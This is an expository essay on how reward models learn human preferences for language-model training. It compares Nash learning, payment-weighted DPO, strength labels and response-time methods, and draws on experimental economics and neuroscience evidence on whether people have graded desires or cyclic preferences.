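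The game could distinguish the two policies if it used strengths of preference instead of win margins. With Ana's graded preferences, B beats the mixture by 3.5, as the dinner beat the coin toss for the concertgoer. With Ben's, B loses by 3.5. Neither result requires giving any response a score. The developer would have to measure those strengths some other way, and in Fishburn's theory she could use lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Ana should be indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise when p × φ(A, B) = (1 − p) × φ(B, C), which again gives p = 8/9.

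Maximizing win probability and maximizing average score can lead to different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 2.2, 0.69 and 0. One policy writes the best response a third of the time and the worst one otherwise, for an average score of 0.73. Another always writes the middle response, for a score of 0.69, yet it beats the first policy 50.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning on scores gives credit for winning by a wide margin, while the game counts only how often a response wins. We can't tell from either result which policy people want more, because the scores come from choice frequencies.

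Across prompts, Nash learning would also give equal credit to the spelling correction and the medical one if each won 99% of the time.

Suppose an annotator's preferences form a cycle, so that she would pay a cent to have A instead of B, a cent to have B instead of C, and a cent to have C instead of A. We also can't say how much A is worth to her, because three trades would bring her back to A, three cents poorer. The developer can learn only how often the model should write each answer from the equilibrium, and that depends on which other answers are available. If the model can no longer write A, it should go from writing B and C equally often to always writing B.

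### Where the cycles come from

Our cycle doesn't require anyone to have cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues construct one from three people, each with a consistent ranking:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues derive these preferences from each person's numerical score for every response. All three people could therefore have graded desires, although no single set of scores represents their combined preferences. The preference model predicts the choice of a randomly chosen person, so a cycle in its predictions can't show that any individual chooses in a cycle.

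The same figures could come from one person who attends to different things on different occasions. An annotator might rank the answers as Person 1 does when she thinks about brevity, as Person 2 does when she thinks about kindness, and as Person 3 does when she thinks about honesty. If she is equally likely to have each of these in mind, she will produce the cycle on her own. Chawla and colleagues offered a similar explanation for cycles in language models' choices, and they show that a model with several rankings predicts those choices better than a model with one.

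Papers on Nash learning often state that human preferences are intransitive, but they offer little evidence from AI training data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) calls pooled human judgements and the verdicts of language models "routinely intransitive". For the claim about people, it cites work from 1954 and 1969. Swamy and colleagues cite the same two works, along with the high rates at which annotators disagree with each other. Such disagreement can produce cycles in pooled judgements, but doesn't guarantee them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says only that cycles may well occur.

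*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested its method on cyclic preferences, but it constructed them from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. It looked for sets of responses where, for example, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty. The four resulting datasets contained between 216 and 363 cases each. They show that changing the criterion between comparisons can produce a cycle, but not that any annotator asked for an overall judgement would have cyclic preferences.

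None of these works measures how often individual annotators choose in cycles. One cycle in an annotator's choices wouldn't be enough to show that her preferences are cyclic, because choice noise produces cycles too. Suppose her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the earlier figures of 75%, 75% and 90%. If she judges each pair once, independently, she will choose in a cycle about 11% of the time. Someone clicking at random would do so 25% of the time.

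## Why order alone is not enough, and how strength can be elicited

Nash learning doesn't need scores for individual responses, but it counts every win equally, however much is at stake. This is a problem when a change to a language model improves some answers and worsens others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum tracked 100 prompts through a DPO training run. After training, the model fit the annotators' choices better overall but worse on 27% of the prompts.

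An example with two models and three prompts shows why order alone is not enough. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while Model B has slightly better spelling or style on the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, Model A is far better.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only the order of responses to each prompt can always select the model a developer prefers. Their proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better medical answer, the other gives the better soup recipe, and the models are otherwise identical. Two developers, Carla and Dan, agree on which medical answer is better and which recipe is better. But Carla prefers the model with the better medical answer, while Dan, who runs a cooking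 website, prefers the one with the better recipe.

Carla and Dan would label every pair of responses identically. A method that relies on the labels alone must therefore select the same model for both of them, and that model will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because Carla and Dan would agree on those too. Selecting a model at random wouldn't help either, since the method would still be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

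Carla and Dan are two people the developer might be, and the labels can't distinguish between them. The theorem is therefore about uncertainty over who the developer is, not compromise between people who disagree. It doesn't apply if some available model gives both the better medical answer and the better recipe. It also assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. If their choices vary, how often they choose each response provides extra information, although, as we have seen, frequency can be a poor guide to importance.

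The same argument applies even if the developer collects more than simple comparisons. Carla and Dan could agree about every lottery between soup recipes and every lottery between medical answers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would then give them the same relative gaps within each prompt. If we doubled all of Dan's gaps between recipes, he would still choose the same lotteries, but he might change his mind about which model is better. The developer still doesn't know how large the gaps between recipes are relative to the gaps between medical answers.

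### What preferences between models reveal

The proof shows that a developer needs to know how much each improvement matters. This may seem to support the desire-based view, but Whitfill and Slocum start from preferences between whole language models, not from desires or preferences between responses. On their definition, a developer prefers one response to another if she would prefer any model that gives the first to an otherwise identical model that gives the second.

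They assume that her preferences between models meet the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on lotteries. They then prove that she ranks models by

value of model π = Σ π(y given x) × r(x, y)

Here π(y given x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y, and the sum runs over all prompts and responses. The mathematics is the same as for bets, because a language model is like a bet whose outcome is a response that depends on which prompt comes up.

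As before, the unit and each prompt's zero point are arbitrary, but her ranking of models determines how large a gap on one prompt is relative to a gap on another. The formula has no separate term for how often users ask each question, so a large gap may reflect how common the prompt is as well as how important the answer is.

Preferences without degrees are enough to measure these gaps if people compare large enough bundles. Suppose a developer would rather fix the medical error than correct the spelling in 20 other answers, but would rather correct the spelling in 30 answers than fix the medical error. If she values each spelling correction equally, the medical correction is worth between 20 and 30 of them to her, and she never had to say how strongly she preferred anything. The theorem is therefore compatible with the preference-based view. Comparisons within one prompt don't reveal strength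 because they leave out trade-offs of this kind.

The argument relies heavily on the independence condition, which implies that the value of a good answer to one prompt doesn't depend on how the model answers the others. A developer who wants her chatbot to have a consistent tone would violate this condition, because the frank answer about the elderly father might be an improvement in a model that is frank elsewhere but a flaw in one that is usually gentle. She could have definite preferences between models even though the frank answer would have no fixed score.

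Asking people to compare whole models is also impractical. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that it could take someone weeks to decide whether she prefers GPT-4o or Grok 3.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators to read a prompt with two responses, place the better response on top, and enter the most they would be happy to pay to get it rather than the other. For some of the data, annotators compared each improvement with a reference improvement that had a value of 1. The five annotators, who were undergraduates and freelancers, made over 25,000 judgements in total. They reported informally that naming a sum took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

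In one case with a high value, 6.34, the prompt was a request for some common data structures. The preferred response listed several, while the other was a spreadsheet error message. In a case with a low value, 0.13, both responses correctly explained what a nuclear family is, but one was more formal and informative.

To train on these sums, Whitfill and Slocum adapted DPO so that the gap between the two responses' implicit scores should match the payment:

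loss = (gap − payment)²

In the earlier DPO example, training had produced a gap of 1.39 between the frank answer and the gentle one. If an annotator's rescaled payment for the frank answer is 3, the loss is 2.6 and further training widens the gap. If the rescaled payment is only 0.2, training narrows the gap. Ordinary DPO would widen the gap in both cases, because the annotator preferred the frank answer.

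The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. The same annotators also chose between the responses to each prompt and named sums for the improvements. Whitfill and Slocum then checked whether each training method put more weight on the preferred model. The method that used payments did so in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for ordinary DPO. The difference comes to 28 cases. DPO did well because the model that wins on most of the three prompts is usually also the preferred one. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent.)

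This is evidence that the sums carry information about trade-offs, which order lacks according to the theorem. However, an annotator who has just priced three improvements may use those prices to decide which model she prefers, in which case her judgement of the models is not an independent check. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller than reported.

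Measured against the annotators' stated sums on held-out data, the implicit score gaps from the payment method had a mean squared error 55.92% lower than those from ordinary DPO. But only the payment method had trained on such sums. The result shows that the sums follow a learnable pattern and that clicks are a poor substitute for them. It can't show that the sums measure how much people care.

In a full training run on the same dataset, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the payment, the payment method scored 56.7% and ordinary DPO 52.8%. The payment method did worse on mainly stylistic improvements, with 55.6% against 66.7%, as we would expect if annotators pay little for style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, it won 5.9% of the time and ordinary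 DPO won 3.8%.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that the spread of the sums doesn't follow a logistic curve. That isn't evidence against the model, which assumes a logistic curve only for the noise in judgements of a given pair. The true gaps can vary in any way across thousands of different pairs.

### What money can measure

The annotators named sums without paying them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly, but people in those studies typically valued ordinary goods. An annotator judging an answer about someone else's father has little experience of buying anything similar.

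Even if she honestly reports the most she would pay, the amount measures the strength of her preference only if a dollar is always worth the same to her. Suppose each extra dollar is harder to give up than the last. Giving up $100 is then more than 20 times as bad for her as giving up $5. If she would pay at most $100 for the medical correction and $5 for a better recipe, she values the correction more than 20 times as much as the recipe, but the ratio of her answers is only 20. Her answers would understate the large differences that the method is meant to capture.

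A dollar is also worth more to some annotators than to others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's sums by their standard deviation, which gives everyone's answers the same spread. This removes differences due to wealth, but also any real difference in how much the annotators care. On a small set of shared cases, the annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

A payment applies to a pair of responses, so it expresses a graded preference between them without requiring an attitude to either one alone. An annotator's payments may also not add up the way differences between scores do, but the training method would still fit scores to them as closely as possible.

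### Ratings and labels for the margin

Money is one of several scales a developer could use to ask about strength directly. Annotators commonly rate each response instead, say from 1 to 5. They can also mark whether the better response is slightly or clearly better.

| What the annotator gives | What it seems to express | What has to stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of money | How much she favours one response over another | The value of a dollar |
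| A rating from 1 to 5 | How good she finds one response | The size of each step on the scale |
| "Slightly better" or "clearly better" | Roughly how much she favours one response over another | The point where "slightly" becomes "clearly" |

Whitfill and Slocum object to ratings because a response rated 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. But developers don't need ratios to be meaningful, because differences between ratings could be meaningful without them, as with degrees Celsius. The problem is that the steps between ratings may be unequal. If going from 1 to 2 means removing a dangerous error and going from 4 to 5 means improving the style, treating both as one point repeats the mistake that the theorem describes.

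The steps also have to be equal across prompts and annotators. An annotator may give a good soup recipe a 5 because it is good for a recipe, and an excellent medical answer a 5 because nothing higher is available. Another annotator may never give a 5. A developer can adjust for generous or strict annotators by comparing each annotator's ratings with that annotator's average, but this won't help if an annotator applies different standards to recipes and medical advice.

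A rating concerns one response, so it looks more like a report of a graded desire than the other two kinds of answer do. But it doesn't show that the attitude behind it concerns only that response, since the annotator may have chosen the rating by comparing the response with others she has read or can imagine.

Labels like "slightly better" avoid the need for a common standard of goodness, because the annotator only has to judge the margin between two responses to the same prompt. But annotators can read the labels as describing either how certain an improvement is or how much it matters. Removing one typo certainly improves an answer, but it hardly matters, so annotators who read the labels the first way will mark the corrected answer "clearly better", and those who read them the second way will mark it "slightly better". If the developer turns the labels into numbers, such as 1 for "slightly"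 and 3 for "clearly", she also assumes that every clear improvement is worth three slight ones.

*ResponseRank* proposes a method that needs only the order of preference strengths. For each annotator, the method pairs a comparison she marked as clear with one she marked as slight, and trains the reward model to give the first a larger difference in reward between its two responses. Suppes and Winet showed that a rich enough set of judgements about which difference is larger determines the relative sizes of all the differences, so in principle a developer doesn't need to assign numbers to the labels.

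The test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements of each pair. Using the strength labels raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). The labels may have been too noisy, and annotators might not give the same ones again. The method was also limited to groups of comparisons that had different labels, and one label was more common than the other.

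Replacing the labels with the level of agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 points. The reward model also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry. But agreement measures how many people prefer a response, and all four might prefer it only slightly. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the better response, so a gain there doesn't show that the model has learnt how much better it is. A developer would also have to pay several people to judge each pair.

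### How long a choice takes

Annotators may reveal how strong their preferences are without answering further questions, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. A slow choice often means that the person found the options almost equally good. For this link between speed and strength, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) cites, among other works, *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), an economics paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices.

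Psychologists explain the link with the drift-diffusion model. Imagine that a person comparing two options keeps a running tally of evidence, which starts at zero. The tally drifts towards the better option at a rate v, equal to the difference in value between the options, but random noise also pushes it up and down. When it reaches a bound a, she chooses one option, and when it reaches −a, she chooses the other. In a simple version of the model, with the amount of noise set to 1,

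P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases. If the options are equally good, the mean time is a². The formula for choices is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with 2av as the gap between scores. With a bound of 1, the model gives these figures:

| Rate (difference in value) | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
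|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 75% | 0.91 |
| 1.1 | 90% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

Someone with a rate of 3 chooses the worse option about once in 400 times, and someone with a rate of 6 about once in 160,000. A developer would need thousands of repeated choices to tell these rates apart, but the mean decision time at a rate of 6 is half that at a rate of 3. Decision times could therefore help distinguish people like Ana and Ben, who always make the same choices. If Ana takes longer to choose between A and B than between B and C, and Ben does the reverse, their times would show that they differ in the relative strength of their preferences.

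To recover the strength, we can code each choice as 1 or −1 and divide the average choice by the average time, which gives v/a. For a rate of 3, this is 0.995/0.332, or about 3.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this calculation in a system that asks a person a series of questions and then recommends the option she likes best. Their example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips alone reveal little about how much a customer dislikes each product, but she will probably be quicker to skip products she hates than those she mildly dislikes.

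Their formulas imply that response times help more at higher rates. If every comparison has a rate of 3 and the bound is 1, a developer without response times needs about 34 times as many comparisons to estimate strength equally well. At a rate of 0.55, she needs only about 1.2 times as many. Choices are more informative when the options are close in value, so she could try to ask only about those, but people take longer to answer such questions, and she doesn't know in advance which options are close.

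Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, then simulated the system's questions and the participant's answers. Using response times consistently reduced the chance of recommending the wrong option. Because the answers came from the fitted model, the test shows how useful response times would be if people behaved as the model predicts.

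### Times for pairs that appear once

The calculation needs an average time for each pair, whereas a reward model's data usually include each pair only once. A developer could train another model to predict the average time from the texts, but errors in its predictions would cause errors in the scores. For example, if the true rate is 3 and the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimated rate is 2.73.

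Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss function that largely removes this error:

loss = (Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Y is the choice, coded as 1 or −1, T is the actual decision time and t is the predicted one. The developer first makes a rough estimate of the gap, r₀, perhaps from choices alone, and then chooses the final estimate, r, that minimises the average loss. The term with r₀ corrects for the difference between actual and predicted times. In the same example, if the predicted time and the rough estimate are both 10% too high, the final estimate is 3.03. The error falls to about 1% because the two 10% errors multiply.

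In their experiments, this loss gave more accurate scores than choices alone or the simpler calculation, including with a neural network trained on about 500,000 generated images. But for the images, they simulated both the choices and the times, using an existing reward model's scores and the drift-diffusion model. The experiments show that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but not whether the times people take to compare images would help.

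*ResponseRank* assumes much less about response times. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps. Suppose an annotator made one choice quickly and another slowly. If the reward model assigns the quick choice a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the training formula gives the observed choices and their order a probability of 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers that probability to 0.22. Bradley-Terry gives the two choices a probability of 0.64 in either case. With only one comparison to rank, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

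In tests with simulated annotators who worked at different speeds, the method matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61 to 83% of the data. It also recovered the sizes of the gaps more accurately. A rival method that assumed an exact formula linking time to strength did worse than Bradley-Terry because it didn't allow for the differences in speed.

The method did poorly with real times on MultiPref, even though it compared each annotator's times only with her own and grouped texts by length. One possible reason is that MultiPref's annotators also had to mark the strength of each preference, rate several qualities and justify their answers. The recorded times therefore covered much more than the time spent choosing.

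### Learning a new person's preferences

Real response times have been more useful in a study of choices between foods. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) wanted a model to predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without further training. They prove that a simple one-layer model can't do this correctly for everyone from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Someone who prefers a food twice as strongly doesn't choose it twice as often, and the simple model can't undo this compression. Dividing choices by response times removes the compression.

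Their conclusion that choices don't contain enough information goes beyond the proof. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that each person values a response by a fixed weighting of its features. Under those assumptions, unlimited choices between sufficiently varied responses would determine the weights, so a more flexible model could in principle recover them. Knowing how long people take to choose makes this easier, particularly when there are few examples.

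A test with simulated people compared versions of GPT-2, a small language model, trained with and without response times. When new people's values were unlike those in the training data, using response times raised the model's accuracy in predicting their choices from 69.4% to 87.5%. For people more like those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

The food data came from 42 participants, who each made between 60 and 200 choices between pairs of foods, with an equal chance of receiving either food in the pair they picked. For participants outside the training data, recorded times raised the model's accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples of their choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. This is better evidence than a simulation provides that the times carry information about preferences. But the sample is small, and the test measured how well the model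 predicted choices, not how well it recovered the strength of preferences.

### Reading, caution and importance

Annotators must read before they decide, and two chatbot answers take much longer to read than the names of a few foods. If one pair takes 40 seconds to read and another takes 60, a difference of a second or two in decision time will be hard to detect. Li and colleagues assume that the time a person spends on anything other than deciding is the same for every question. In their simulations, subtracting this time made little difference. Sawarni and colleagues warn that with language, this time may depend on the text.

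A developer could estimate the reading time from the length of the texts and subtract it. Sawarni and colleagues prove that small errors in this estimate have little effect on their method. But reading and deciding may overlap. An annotator who finds a dangerous error in the first line may stop reading, while one who finds it in the last line will seem to have a weaker preference because they took longer. Crowdworkers may also be distracted, and Li and colleagues suggest tracking their eyes to tell when they are paying attention.

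Differences in caution can also distort estimates of preference strength. In the drift-diffusion model, a more cautious person has a higher bound, so she waits for more evidence and makes fewer mistakes. Dividing choices by response times gives v/a, the rate divided by the bound, so someone twice as cautious appears to have preferences half as strong. One annotator's preferences can still be compared with each other if her caution is constant, but she may be more careful with medical questions than with recipes. Suppose she has a rate of 6 and a bound of 2 for a medical question, and a rate of 3 and a bound of 1 for a recipe question. Both choices take 0.33 on average, even though her medical preference is twice as strong.

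We could separate caution from strength if we also knew how often she made each choice. The logarithm of the odds is 2av, and multiplying it by v/a gives 2v², which doesn't depend on the bound. But the odds are hardest to estimate accurately when preferences are strong, which is when response times would be most useful. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a method based on this idea performed less consistently than dividing choices by response times.

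Even perfectly measured response times might not measure importance. The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in value. If the rate also depends on how easy the difference is to see, response times have the same weakness as choice frequencies, and a typo that an annotator spots at once would seem to matter more than a wrong dosage that takes her a minute to find. Asking the annotator what each correction is worth avoids this weakness, because she can answer after she has found the error.

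Response times could still help test whether an annotator's preferences fit together the way scores do. Dividing choices by times gives a separate strength for each pair, whether or not the individual responses have scores. If her caution is constant, a researcher could check whether her strengths for A over B and for B over C add up to her strength for A over C. The studies by Li and colleagues, Sawarni and colleagues, and Sun, Xu and Wei all assume that strengths add up this way.

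## What experiments show about human valuing and about annotators' labels

Every method of eliciting the strength of desires depends on people having fairly steady desires. Schulz thinks the way people choose gives some reason to doubt that they do, partly because some people make intransitive choices.

In Schulz's example, a person prefers option A to B by 9, B to C by 1, and C to A by 5. No fixed strengths of desire could produce these figures, because the first two would put A 10 ahead of C. Graded preferences needn't add up in this way, so her choices are consistent with the preference-based view.

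Someone who believes in graded desires can explain cyclic choices in other ways. The person choosing may have made a mistake, since noisy choices sometimes form a cycle even when the underlying scores are consistent. Her desires may also have changed between questions, as when someone picks cake over fruit, eats the cake and then wants nothing sweet.

We may also have described her options too coarsely. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome imagines Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. If staying home instead of mountaineering is a different option from staying home instead of visiting Rome, Maurice has four options and no cycle. His desires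 could then have strengths of 3 for staying home instead of visiting Rome, 2 for visiting Rome, 1 for mountaineering and 0 for staying home instead of mountaineering.

If this reply always let us split an option in two, no choices could ever be evidence against graded desires. Broome therefore allows a split only where a person can rationally care about the difference. The reply also doesn't help a developer whose reward model gives a response the same score whatever the annotator could have chosen instead.

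### Cycles in choices between bets

Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment on cycles in 1969. He offered Harvard students pairs of bets from this set:

| Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances of winning as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring bets looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to ignore that small difference and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and last bets and take the better odds. Someone who does this prefers each bet to the next one, but prefers the last to the first. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown signs of this pattern in a first session, then offered them each pair 20 times.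 Most of the eight showed this circular preference more often than not.

An annotator could do the same with text. Suppose a developer edits an answer five times, making it slightly warmer and slightly less accurate each time. The annotator might choose the warmer version at every step because she overlooks the small loss of accuracy, but still choose the first version over the last.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober dispute this reading of the data in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), which reconsiders Tversky's results and those of more than 20 other studies. They argue that a person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if she never has a cyclic preference, because she may switch between several consistent rankings. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If she always chooses according to some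 ranking, the frequencies of these three choices therefore can't add up to more than 200%. Someone who makes each choice 65% of the time (195% in total) may always have had a consistent ranking, but no mixture of rankings could produce 75% for each. Regenwetter and colleagues found that many of the supposed demonstrations of intransitivity were compatible with such mixtures.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied in the same year that frequencies leave out important information. Suppose someone's preferences go round the circle in one direction in 60% of sessions and in the other direction in 40%. She never has a consistent ranking, yet her frequencies total 180%, so she passes the test. Researchers can detect this only by looking at which answers a person gives in the same session.

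David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported systematic cycles in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018), using lotteries chosen so that each was likely to pay more than the next. Three bets on the roll of a die show how this is possible:

| Bet | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

B pays more than A on four of the six faces, C pays more than B on four, and A pays more than C on four. Someone who always picks the bet that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, although all three bets offer the same prizes with the same chances.

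Regret can produce the opposite cycle. In Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 theory, people compare what they would win with what they would have won from the other bet, and large differences can count disproportionately. Suppose that a $20 difference matters four times as much as a $10 difference. Someone choosing between A and B then counts 1 against A for each of the first two columns and 4 in its favour for the third, so she favours A by 2. By the same calculation, she favours B over C by 2 and C over A by 2.

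These are graded preferences of the kind Schulz describes, but the person who has them may also have steady graded desires. She always wants $30 more than $20 and $20 more than $10. She has no fixed strength of desire for each bet as a whole, because how much she values a prize depends on what she would have won otherwise. Cycles are therefore evidence against fixed scores for whole options, but people may still have graded desires for the things that make up those options.

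The experiments are also weaker evidence for degrees than Schulz's example suggests. They record which bet people chose and how often, but nobody has measured degrees like the 9, 1 and 5 in that example. Tversky's rule would produce a cycle even in someone whose preferences had no degrees. Researchers also designed these bets to produce cycles, so we can infer little from the results about how often cycles occur among ordinary pairs of chatbot answers.

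### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

If a desire has a single strength, different ways of measuring it should at least give the same answer about which of two desires is stronger. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the bet people choose is often not the one they price higher. One of their bets gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

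Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students to choose between a safe bet and a long shot in a series of pairs, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safe bet but asked for more money for the long shot, and 127 students did this every time they chose the safe bet.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They suspected, among other things, that the students had no reason to answer carefully, so they ran the experiment for real money. The reversals were at least as common as when no money was at stake.

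In a 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, only about a tenth of preference reversals were cycles. In a reversal, someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot higher, say at $5 against $3.75. If these prices are right, she should prefer the long shot to $4.40 in cash, and $4.40 to the safe bet, which forms a cycle with her original choice. The experiment tested this by also offering people cash in place of the bets. Most reversals occurred because people had priced the long shot too high, and would take less cash in its place.

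Reversals therefore give Schulz's argument little support, but they make it hard to treat choice and price as two measures of how strong a desire is. People seem to focus on the $16 prize when they name a price, and to give more weight to the odds when they choose. Someone who believes in graded desires can say that the choice reflects the desire and the price distorts it, but she needs a reason to trust the choice over the price. Slovic later concluded that people often have no complete ranking beforehand, and construct their preferences when asked.

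The same distortion could affect the sums that Whitfill and Slocum collected from annotators. Their annotators first chose the better response and then put a price on the improvement, so the price could never contradict the choice. But the size of the price could still depend on what a question about money brings to mind. For example, an annotator might name a large sum for a better answer about tax because tax already involves money.

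Ratings and direct comparisons of chatbot answers also conflict. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, choices between the same responses. They then worked out which response the ratings favoured. Over 500 comparisons by human annotators, the two methods gave the same result 40.6% of the time and favoured opposite responses 14.2% of the time. In the other 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner.

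Bansal and colleagues describe this as about 60% inconsistency, but most of it involves ties, and a coarse scale will often give two slightly different responses the same rating. When the ratings and the comparisons both produced a winner, the winner was the same about two-thirds of the time. Some of the remaining conflict may come from disagreement between annotators. In one example they discuss, different annotators seem to have given the ratings and the comparisons. On a set of comparisons with several judgements each, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half an agreement.

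Whether people compared or rated answers still affected how good a trained system appeared to be. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI system's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with a reference model's answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the apparent advantage of comparisons disappeared, with gains of about 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

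Annotators often agree more when they compare responses than when they rate them one at a time. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), annotators agreed on 57.3% of comparisons but only 44.2% of scores for single responses. These percentages are hard to compare, because two people answering at random would agree half the time when choosing between two options, but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale.

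*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the rankings that the two methods produce. For aesthetic quality, each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 when annotators compared items, and at between 0.71 and 0.87 when they scored items one at a time. The annotators also used the scale very differently, with one giving the highest or lowest score to 10% of items and another to 81%.

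This doesn't show that preferences are more basic than desires. Most people can judge which of two suitcases is heavier more reliably than they can estimate either one's weight in kilograms, but each suitcase still has its own weight.

### Values and comparisons in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked more directly for values of single options. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported on monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey chose one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple, for instance, they would count a drop of grape as worth three of apple. They also recorded the firing of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others tracked which juice it chose.

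Two years later, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that the cells' response to a given juice didn't depend on which other juice was on offer. The desire-based view predicts this, since a fixed desire should have the same strength whatever the alternative.

According to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupts monkeys' comparison of the values of different juices without changing the values themselves. A change in one value would shift a monkey's choices towards one juice, whereas a disrupted comparison should only make them more erratic. If experimenters can disrupt the comparison alone, the brain seems to have something like separate values to compare.

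In *Does the Brain Calculate Value?* (2011), Ivo Vlaev, Nick Chater and colleagues arrange theories of choice along a spectrum. At one end, the brain calculates a value for each option and picks the option with the highest. At the other, choices depend directly on comparisons, perhaps without the brain calculating value at all. They review evidence that has moved researchers towards the comparative end.

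Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv go further in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2021), arguing that the brain may have no common scale of value and that animals can learn directly which actions to take. On this view, a cell's firing can rise and fall with a calculated value even if the brain doesn't use that value to choose.

This objection is harder to dismiss because, as *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* explains, researchers inferred relative values from the monkeys' choices and then used those values to interpret the cells. Values calculated from choices will match some activity in any brain region that helps to produce the choices. The stimulation experiments are better evidence, because in them researchers change the brain's activity and observe what happens to the choices.

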